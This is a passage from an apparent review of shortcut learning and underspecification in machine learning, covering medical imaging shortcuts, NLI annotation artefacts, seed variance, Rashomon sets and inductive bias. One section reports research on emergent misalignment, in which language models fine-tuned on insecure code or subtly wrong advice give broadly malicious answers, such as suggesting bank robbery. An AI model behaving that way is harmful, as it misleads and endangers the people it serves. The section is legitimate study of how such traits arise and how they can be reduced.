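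DeGrave and colleagues' first collection combined the NIH images with 408 radiographs from a public repository, many of them cut out of scientific articles. Their second used two sources from the same region of Spain, prepared by overlapping teams, and they expected it to be safer. Networks trained on the first collection had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it but 0.76 on the second. Networks trained on the second scored 0.995 on its held-out images and 0.70 on the first. The margin above chance (an AUC of 0.5) shrank by about 47% for the first group of networks and about 60% for the second.

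Differences in labeling might have caused the drop. Articles tend to show lungs with visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues retrained the networks, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The AUC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74. Simpler models also did much worse on the other collection.

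They also altered images to see what the networks relied on. In one test, they swapped the markers that label the left or right side between an image with COVID-19 and one without. This raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 for the image without it from about one in a million to about one half. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, very few had as large an effect. But for another pair, in which a method for highlighting influential pixels had not picked out the markers, swapping them had no more effect than swapping random patches.

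In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The COVID-19 images came from Germany and the other pneumonia images from the NIH, and all were cropped to the lungs to remove letters, dates and arrows. The network had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images but only 0.38 on images from new sources. A score below chance suggests that some feature the network associated with COVID-19 was more common in the new pneumonia images than in the new COVID-19 images. When both classes came from the same Spanish region, the AUC was 0.96 on held-out images and 0.63 on new sources, so using similar sources reduced the problem but did not remove it.

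The results were better when a single national collection supplied both classes. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published types of model on 20,515 examinations from 25 UK hospital centres. The models performed adequately on UK patients, including those at a Leeds hospital that supplied no training data, and about as well as radiologists. But they did poorly on images from a hospital in Granada, Spain, and often failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases. Shortcuts may explain part of the drop in Granada, but the data also differed in other ways, including that the Spanish team had selected its images by hand.

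A test at a new hospital won't expose a shortcut that also works there. Zech and colleagues discuss networks meant to find a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so many of the positive images show one. A network that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals but miss patients arriving at an emergency department, who have no tube yet. The first Epic Sepsis Model had a similar weakness when doctors' orders showed that they already suspected sepsis.

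DeGrave and colleagues suspected that shortcuts also accounted for some of the AUC that remained on outside images, and concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They showed that networks trained on one collection could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well on the other. Judging by their figures, though, these two features probably did little to raise the outside scores. Men were slightly more common in the COVID-19 source in both collections, but sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54. The direction of the beam would have misled the networks, because front-to-back images were less common in the COVID-19 source than in the other source in the first collection (26% against 40%) but more common in the second (58% against 5%). Patient positioning is a better candidate because it differed between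 the sources in a similar way in both collections, but DeGrave and colleagues didn't measure its contribution.

### Guessing the answer without the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, it got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it got about 53% right, compared with about 35%.

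The clues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Online workers read a premise, often a photo caption, and had to write one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. An easy way to write a false sentence is to add "nobody" or "never", or to say that everyone is asleep. For a sentence that might be true, workers often invented a purpose. The instructions probably encouraged this. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", their example of a sentence that follows was "There are animals outdoors", and their example of one that might be true described some puppies running "to catch a stick". Words like "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a sentence that follows. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts.

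The artefacts lie in how often certain words and labels occur together, so they can occur even when every label is correct. Deleting examples can create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign that the hypothesis doesn't contradict the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those that the premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong, to see how much full models depended on these clues. The best of three models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers inferred that such models rely heavily on artefacts. This is a reasonable reading, but some of the easier examples may have been easy for legitimate reasons, such as a hypothesis that only replaces "dog" with "animal". The 72.7% score on the second group suggests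 that the model also got useful information from the premise.

Word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis can also be a shortcut. In SNLI, 8.8% of the hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words from it, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis that uses only the premise's words is therefore about 96% likely to follow from it. But "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", even though both sentences use the same words.

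McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS from many such cases. It covers three rules that usually work. The first accepts any hypothesis made of the premise's words, the second accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, and the third accepts any complete grammatical part of the premise. Under the second rule, "The nurse near the pilot slept" would imply that the pilot slept. Under the third, "If the shop opens, the baker sings" would imply that the shop opens. Models trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on HANS, even BERT, which was then among the best language models.

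Ordinary training still gives BERT this weakness. In *UNMASK* (2026), a small version of BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS, where guessing would give about 50%. On the HANS examples where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow, it scored only 9.5%, far below chance, though that figure varied widely between runs. BERT must have accepted most of these hypotheses, as a model following the overlap rule would.

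BERT's score is weak evidence about current large language models, which are much larger and learn from far more text. HANS is also a less reliable test for them. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes how HANS sentences come from templates. The dataset has been public since 2019, so a recent model may have been trained on it, and a good score could then reflect familiarity with the test. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) builds a broader test set for large models, combining 3,000 HANS examples for each of the three rules with other tests, including one that rewrites premises in the style of the Bible.

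Annotation artefacts also appear when language models write the data instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three large language models write hypotheses, and classifiers that saw only the hypotheses could still guess many of the labels. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on those written by people, so the models may share artefacts of their own. The old clues also remain in SNLI itself, where *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that saw only the hypothesis.

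### Patterns that people cannot see

A shortcut is arguably a fault only by human standards, since nothing in the star-and-moon pictures makes shape the correct rule and location the wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations.

The objection is more serious for patterns that people can't perceive. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks can classify an image using fine variations almost invisible to the human eye. Suppose such a pattern appears in every photograph of a cat that anyone will ever take and in no other photograph. A network that relied on it would recognise cats reliably, and it would be odd to call this a failure merely because people recognise cats differently. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues note, builders may want a model to do better than people, which could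 require noticing signs that doctors miss.

Whether a pattern is a shortcut doesn't depend on whether people can see it. Mount Sinai's radiographs could contain two faint textures that no radiologist can see, one caused by infected lungs and the other by the hospital's file compression. Both would raise the joint model's held-out score, but only the texture caused by infection would be likely to help in Indiana. The metal tokens are easy to see but would still be a shortcut.

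Human intentions matter because the builders decide where the model has to work, but whether a rule fails there is a question of fact. If the model ranks patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH on a single list, the difference in pneumonia rates is useful information, and the model can correct for it just as a clinic corrects for its own illness rate. The builders could even supply the hospital's name as an input. If the model has to choose which Mount Sinai patients a radiologist should see first, the name is the same for every patient and doesn't help, so most of the apparent gain from 0.805 to 0.931 has no value.

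Some patterns hold in all ordinary images but are easy to alter. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which tiny changes, invisible to people, completely disrupt a network's predictions. Someone sorting holiday photographs may never meet an image altered this way, but a website that uses a network to block forbidden images probably will, because people trying to get past the block can look for such changes and make them.

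## Underspecification: many different rules that fit equally well

In the mole archive, a network that ignored the ink got a worse held-out score than one that used it. With the stars and moons, using the shape rule doesn't lower the held-out score, but builders can't identify that rule from the score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that have about the same held-out score but behave differently elsewhere.

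The two problems lead to different results when people repeat the training. If a network needs the ink to get the best score, every well-trained network should use it and fail in the same way at a clinic that marks every mole. If networks can get the best score with or without the ink, networks that differ only by chance may fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

### Epidemics that start the same way

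The simplest example in the paper is an epidemic forecast. The standard model divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −β × S × I / N,  dI/dt = β × S × I / N − I / D,  dR/dt = I / D.

β is the number of people an infectious person infects per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic S is nearly N, so dI/dt is about (β − 1/D) × I, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early counts of infectious people reveal only that difference. If it is 0.2 a day, infections double about every three and a half days, and any D fits as long as β = 0.2 + 1/D.

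The later course depends on the product βD, the number of people whom one infectious person infects at the start. Infections peak when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S has fallen to N/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first gives

dI/dS = −1 + N / (βD × S).

Integrating this from the start, when S is nearly N and I nearly 0, gives I = N − S + (N/βD) × ln(S/N). At the peak, the infectious share of the population is therefore

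I_peak / N = 1 − [1 + ln(βD)] / (βD).

| D, in days | β, per day | Early growth, per day | βD | Infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | 48% |

Suppose ten people in a city of a million are infectious on the first day. After 20 days, the models with D = 2 and D = 10 both predict about 545 infectious people. Their predictions differ by about three people, which is much less than the noise in real counts. Holding out some of the 20 days as a test wouldn't help, because both models would predict those days almost perfectly. Yet the model with D = 2 predicts a peak of 45,000 infectious people, and the model with D = 10 predicts 300,000.

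D'Amour and colleagues fitted the transmission rate β and the infectious period D to simulated counts from early in an epidemic. They found that the forecast depended on the program's starting guess for D. The counts were generated from the model's own equations, so a wrong model of the disease wasn't to blame. Information from another source would help. Doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious, which gives D, and the growth rate then determines β.

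### Changing only the random seed

Nobody can list a neural network's alternative rules in a table like that. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times and changed only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests, each designed to check a required behaviour that the held-out score does not measure. They looked for results that varied widely between runs, that the held-out score could not predict, and that luck with particular test examples could not fully explain.

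Their 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other pictures, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the smaller ImageNet collection 30 separate times. The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average percentage correct, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

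| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Sampling error on 50,000 pictures is only about 0.2 points, too small to explain this. A copy's score on ordinary pictures also did little to predict its score on damaged ones. ObjectNet was a partial exception, because BiT copies that scored higher on ordinary pictures tended to score higher there too (rank correlation 0.47).

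But all the copies shared most of the failure on pixelated pictures. A ResNet-50 two standard deviations above the average would still get about three quarters of them wrong. The seed affected how badly a copy did, but the experiment doesn't show that any seed would have produced a network that handles pixelation well. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because builders also choose learning rates, batch sizes and much else for convenience, and changing those might produce a wider range of models.

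They found a similar pattern in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the network, which differed only in the random starting point for fine-tuning, varied more in AUC on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the extra variation was larger than the small sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard scores to choose between those two copies.

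The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of the network seemed to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, but only one of the four types tested showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03). Across four tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result about one time in nine. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

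D'Amour and colleagues' study of acute kidney injury comes closer to showing that a model can use a better rule without losing accuracy. The model predicts the injury from hospital records, and its copies depended to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. When doctors order tests, and which ones they order, may vary from one hospital to another. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed the time stamps from the inputs, and the new model did just as well on held-out patients.

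### A hundred copies of BERT

The widest spread appeared on HANS, the test of sentence pairs that word-overlap rules get wrong. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The copies all started with the same pretrained language model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

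On held-out MultiNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap the subject and the object, they scored between 0% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The copies were fairly consistent in five of the six main HANS categories. Almost all the variation came from the sixth, where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words and doesn't follow from it.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 copies. The copies that did relatively well on word overlap and the copies that failed badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. Training therefore led the copies to at least two kinds of solution with nearly the same score on MultiNLI, rather than toward one solution at different speeds.

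D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the seed for its initial training on general text. Both seeds affected the HANS results, and the rank correlation between MultiNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07. They also tested whether models that work out whom a pronoun refers to rely on stereotypes about jobs. One hundred copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test, but the correlation between each copy's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed shifted the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

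Choosing the seed with the best ordinary test score does not always yield a better model, even on the ordinary task. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller BERT on a task of recognising sentences that mean the same thing. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21, so most of the apparent differences came from the particular test examples. The runs in the top 15% on one held-out set were only 0.09 points better than average on another. Runs of the larger BERT did have real differences, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, so selecting by score would help there, but only with the ordinary task.

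Seeds still matter for much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek. All three copies reasoned entirely in Greek, as the training examples required, but their average accuracies were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The least accurate copy left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Three runs are too few to establish how large the variation usually is, but they show that performance can vary while a trained behaviour stays the same.

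### A thousand genetic risk scores

Underspecification also occurs in models simpler than neural networks, such as polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome are often inherited together, so a variant that affects the trait may have neighbours that predict the trait almost as well. Researchers therefore sort variants into clusters and include one representative of each.

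D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure from the UK Biobank, a large British collection of health and genetic data, by choosing different representative genetic variants each time. All 1,000 predicted about equally well for held-out British people, but their accuracy varied far more among participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two groups was 0.135, so a score's rank in the British group would explain only about 2% of the variation in its rank in the other group. A standard method for picking the representative variants did slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better outside it.

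A likely reason is that genetic variants that occur together in one population don't always do so in another. Suppose variant A raises eye pressure, and variant B has no effect but nearly always accompanies A in Britain. British records can't show which variant raises eye pressure. In a population where only half the people with A also have B, a score that uses B instead of A misses half of those at higher risk. A linear model could use A without losing any accuracy in Britain.

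### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew long before deep learning that many models can fit the same data. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites examples going back to 1989. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several people give conflicting accounts of one crime. According to *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), he reported it in linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks. Researchers now call a group of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set.

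*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes predictive multiplicity from the Rashomon effect. In the Rashomon effect, two models may make the same predictions but weight the inputs differently, so they support different explanations. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same cases. If two yes-or-no models each misclassify 10% of loan applicants, they can disagree about up to 20%, and whether an applicant gets a loan may depend on which model the bank trained. Such disagreement is common, with pairs of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies disagreeing on 6.9% of held-out MultiNLI examples, and pairs of ResNet-50 copies on 16% of ImageNet pictures.

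*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) uses "multiplicity" more broadly, for any practically important difference in behaviour between equally accurate models. It adds that conflicting predictions are not always bad. A bank with many equally accurate models can pick one that also meets another requirement, such as being easy to explain to applicants.

D'Amour and colleagues' contribution was to test these models outside the distribution on which they looked equally good. Counting conflicting predictions on held-out cases would not have distinguished the shape rule from the location rule.

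### Narrow training and broad traits

Developers often fine-tune language models on narrow sets of examples, which usually fit several broader rules. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with correct answers in capitalised Spanish. A model could fit these examples by using capitalised Spanish only for maths or for everything, and testing it on held-out maths questions can't distinguish the two rules. After training, the model also used Spanish and capitals in its answers to unrelated prompts.

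The researchers could change which habit spread by putting an instruction before each training example and leaving it out after training. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated prompts in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the named habit less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In another experiment, half of the maths answers in the training data were in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.

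A more worrying case began with a discovery by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. (Some of the same researchers later described a wider range of such effects as "weird generalization".)

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the effect depended on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers with three seeds and tested them on 44 varied prompts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not.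 When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. In a separate study that Wang and colleagues cite, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found the effect in every model and domain it tested, but only rarely after training on good advice.

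The bad car advice fits both a narrow rule about cars and a broad rule about being malicious in general. Training seems to produce the broad rule quite consistently, so retraining with new seeds might never reveal that a narrow one was possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow rule by varying how the learning rate changed while a model trained on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the examples as well as the others but showed clearly less misalignment elsewhere.

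Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how narrow and broad effects are related in five models. For example, they trained the models on unsafe medical advice and compared how often the models gave unsafe answers to medical questions and to do-it-yourself questions. After a standard transformation of the rates, the results lay close to one straight line for all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it gave unsafe do-it-yourself advice less often only if it also gave unsafe medical advice less often.

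The relation did change with where in the network the learning took place. A network processes its input through a series of layers, and the researchers updated only three at a time. For medical and do-it-yourself questions, the slope of the line was 0.63 when they updated the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated the last three. Once a model had learned the medical behaviour well, updating only the last layers produced less unsafe advice on other subjects for the same rate of unsafe medical advice. The model could therefore have learned a narrower rule without learning the medical behaviour less well, but ordinary training did not select that rule. Flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers they updated.

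The training method may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Full training updates all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation trains only a small set of added weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a finding by Drake and Eberstadt that low-rank adaptation shifted a model's internal activity towards a misaligned persona, while full training on the same insecure code did not. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods by the answers a model gave, and the slopes differed by at most 0.13.

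### Averaging models and varying the data

Training many models and averaging their predictions doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose that shape is the correct rule for telling stars from moons, but 60 of 100 networks use location and only 40 use shape. A majority vote gets every picture wrong where the two rules disagree, while a single network chosen at random has a 40% chance of getting those pictures right. For the epidemic, averaging the peaks of 4.5% and 30% gives about 17%, which is wrong whichever peak is correct.

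D'Amour and colleagues tried averaging with their ResNet-50 copies. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures improved substantially as they added copies, and stress-test results also improved. On pixelated pictures, however, the average of all 50 never beat the best single copy. That comparison slightly favors the single copy, because builders can identify the best one only by testing on pixelated pictures. Without such a test, builders may still do better with an average than with one copy picked at random.

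Disagreement between copies can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Agreement is less informative, since a hundred networks that all used location would agree and still be wrong. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* reviews some methods that adjust models until their predictions match, but matching predictions can still be wrong.

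More varied data can settle which rule a model learns if they include cases where the rules give different answers. A few pictures of stars in the moons' quarters, for example, would count against the location rule. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on just over a hundred examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Correct health advice reduced misaligned answers nearly as much, to 0.5%, but did less to remove the narrower trait, so the model remained more likely to write insecure code.

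Mixing good examples into the original training set was less dependable. In sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, but 25% was enough when the bad examples gave subtly wrong health advice.

Varied training data does not guarantee that copies of a model will behave alike either. BiT had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures and did better than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies varied more than twice as much when the contrast changed. Copies of larger language models do seem to agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that their predictions grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models diverged and never converged again. The convergence was stronger for common words than for rare ones, and models can converge on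 a shortcut as well as on the intended rule.

Data that settle one choice may leave others open. Among D'Amour and colleagues' BERT copies, success on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of success on another. Suppose a training set leaves ten yes-or-no choices open and chance settles each like a coin toss. A model then has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right. Adding examples that settle one choice raises this to one in 512, so builders who care about all ten need examples for each, or a reason to expect training to favour the right answers.

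## Why training picks one rule rather than another

D'Amour and colleagues got networks that differed a good deal by changing the random seed, but the results of training are not entirely random. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated pictures, and training a language model on wrong advice about cars reliably made it malicious in general. Training therefore consistently produces some of the rules that fit the data rather than others. This tendency, called inductive bias, can come from the type of network, the loss function or the way training adjusts the weights.

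### No learning without a preference

A procedure with no preference among rules could not learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. Someone has tried six kinds and wants to predict the other two. Those two could turn out in four ways, all consistent with the first six. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one of the four cases, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in the last. Averaged over the four cases, every method is therefore wrong half the time, including one that predicts the seventh kind will be tasty because the first six were not.

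The no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, extends this to any number of inputs. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data. Builders normally test several algorithms on held-out data and keep the best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, over all possible problems, keeping the worst would give better results than this as often as it gave worse ones.

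The argument depends on an average that counts every labelling equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since each unseen label is then an independent coin toss. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that learning has a chance only if we exclude problems whose labels follow no system. Wolpert uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world, and concludes that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is relying on an assumption about which problems occur.

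Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a learning procedure whose only input is data must have a built-in bias. But they argue that many standard methods take a second input, a set of candidate rules that people choose for each problem. Minimising the training error can then be justified relative to those candidates, without a general claim about the world.

Held-out scores also remain informative despite the theorem. If labels were coin tosses, a model would get about half of 10,000 new pictures right, and would almost never reach 92% by luck. A score of 92% is therefore overwhelming evidence against random labels, for anyone who gave a more orderly labelling any reasonable chance to begin with. But the held-out pictures never include a star in one of the moons' quarters. The data leave the label of such a picture open, so the model's inductive bias determines its answer.

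### A two-feature example

A model with two weights shows where such a bias can come from. The label y is 1 or −1, equally often. The task feature x₁ is 0.1 × y, so its sign always matches the label. The shortcut x₂ equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the other 10%. The model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the label from the sign of s. Training minimises the average logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ys)), which shrinks as the score moves further to the correct side of zero.

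Both weights start at zero. The downhill direction for each weight is then half the average of y times its feature:

task feature: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05  shortcut: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4.

The first step moves the shortcut's weight eight times as far, although the task feature is the better predictor. With a step size of 1 and the average taken over the whole distribution, training goes on like this (the last two columns give ys, which is positive when the answer is right):

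| Step | Task weight | Shortcut weight | Score when the features agree | Score when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.40 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −1.9 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 1.4 | 2.8 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

For the first thousand steps or so, the model gets every conflicting case wrong. The shortcut's weight soon stops growing, because the conflicting cases pull it down as hard as the other cases push it up. The task weight keeps rising, but slowly, and each unit of it adds only 0.1 to the score.

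The eventual winner can be worked out without following the steps. When some weights classify every training example correctly, the logistic loss can always fall further by making them larger, so training never quite finishes. A linear model's weights do, however, settle into a direction, that of the maximum-margin solution, which consists of the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, build on this result, which they credit to Soudry and colleagues. Here the requirements are

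0.1w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and 0.1w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives w₁ ≥ 10, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are 10 for the task feature and 0 for the shortcut. So in the long run the model relies only on the task feature.

If the training data contain no conflicting cases, the second requirement disappears. The smallest weights are then about 0.10 for the task feature and 0.99 for the shortcut. Their squares add up to 0.99, while using the task feature alone would take a weight of 10, whose square is 100. The model with the smallest weights gets every held-out example right, but it scores −0.98 on every conflicting case and so gets them all wrong. More training doesn't help because the weights stay in the same proportion from the first step onwards.

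In principle, a single conflicting example would be enough to change the rule the model ends up with, but the change might take a very long time. If one case in a thousand conflicts, instead of one in ten, the model needs about 220,000 steps before it gets such cases right. Someone who stopped training earlier would see a held-out score of 99.9%.

### Features that are easy to extract

The task feature's weight grew more slowly than the shortcut's at first only because the feature's values were small. If the feature had been recorded in units a tenth the size, its values would have been 1 or −1, and the first step would have moved its weight by 0.5, more than the shortcut's 0.4. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily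 a model can extract it from the input.

In one study, researchers built datasets from two hidden features, a task feature and a shortcut, and varied how predictive and how available the shortcut was. The task feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a larger number before mixing both features into a list of 100 inputs. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, because some use of a predictive shortcut is justified. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large, networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. This excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

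In images, a feature's size can affect its availability. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. ResNet-18, a small standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the worse guide. The team also used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the kind of bird. Networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the bird. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong setting. This may be why networks relied on the grass and failed to recognise the cow.

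Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias in linear models, which seems to contradict the two-feature example. This is probably because their two features were noisy, so no weights classified everything correctly. The loss then has one lowest point, and multiplying a feature by ten divides its best weight by ten. A linear model that trains for long enough reaches that point whatever the scale of the features. In the two-feature example, many weights fit the data perfectly, and scale affects which of them training finds.

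For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), the paper derives a formula in which the bias depends on availability multiplied by a measure of predictivity. By that formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time if the less accurate feature is at least about 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes a very wide network and uses several approximations, so 1.24 is a rough estimate.

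### Simple features

A feature can also be hard to use because its relation to the label is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many cuts along it are needed to separate the classes, with fewer cuts meaning a simpler feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one cut, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

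Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by shuffling the values of one feature among the test examples and checking whether the predictions changed. When they shuffled the simple feature, trained networks did no better than chance. Shuffling all the banded features, each of which predicted the label perfectly, made no difference, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the bands with full accuracy. The researchers also proved that, for one-hidden-layer networks on a simplified version of these data, training leaves the weights on the banded feature close to their random starting values.

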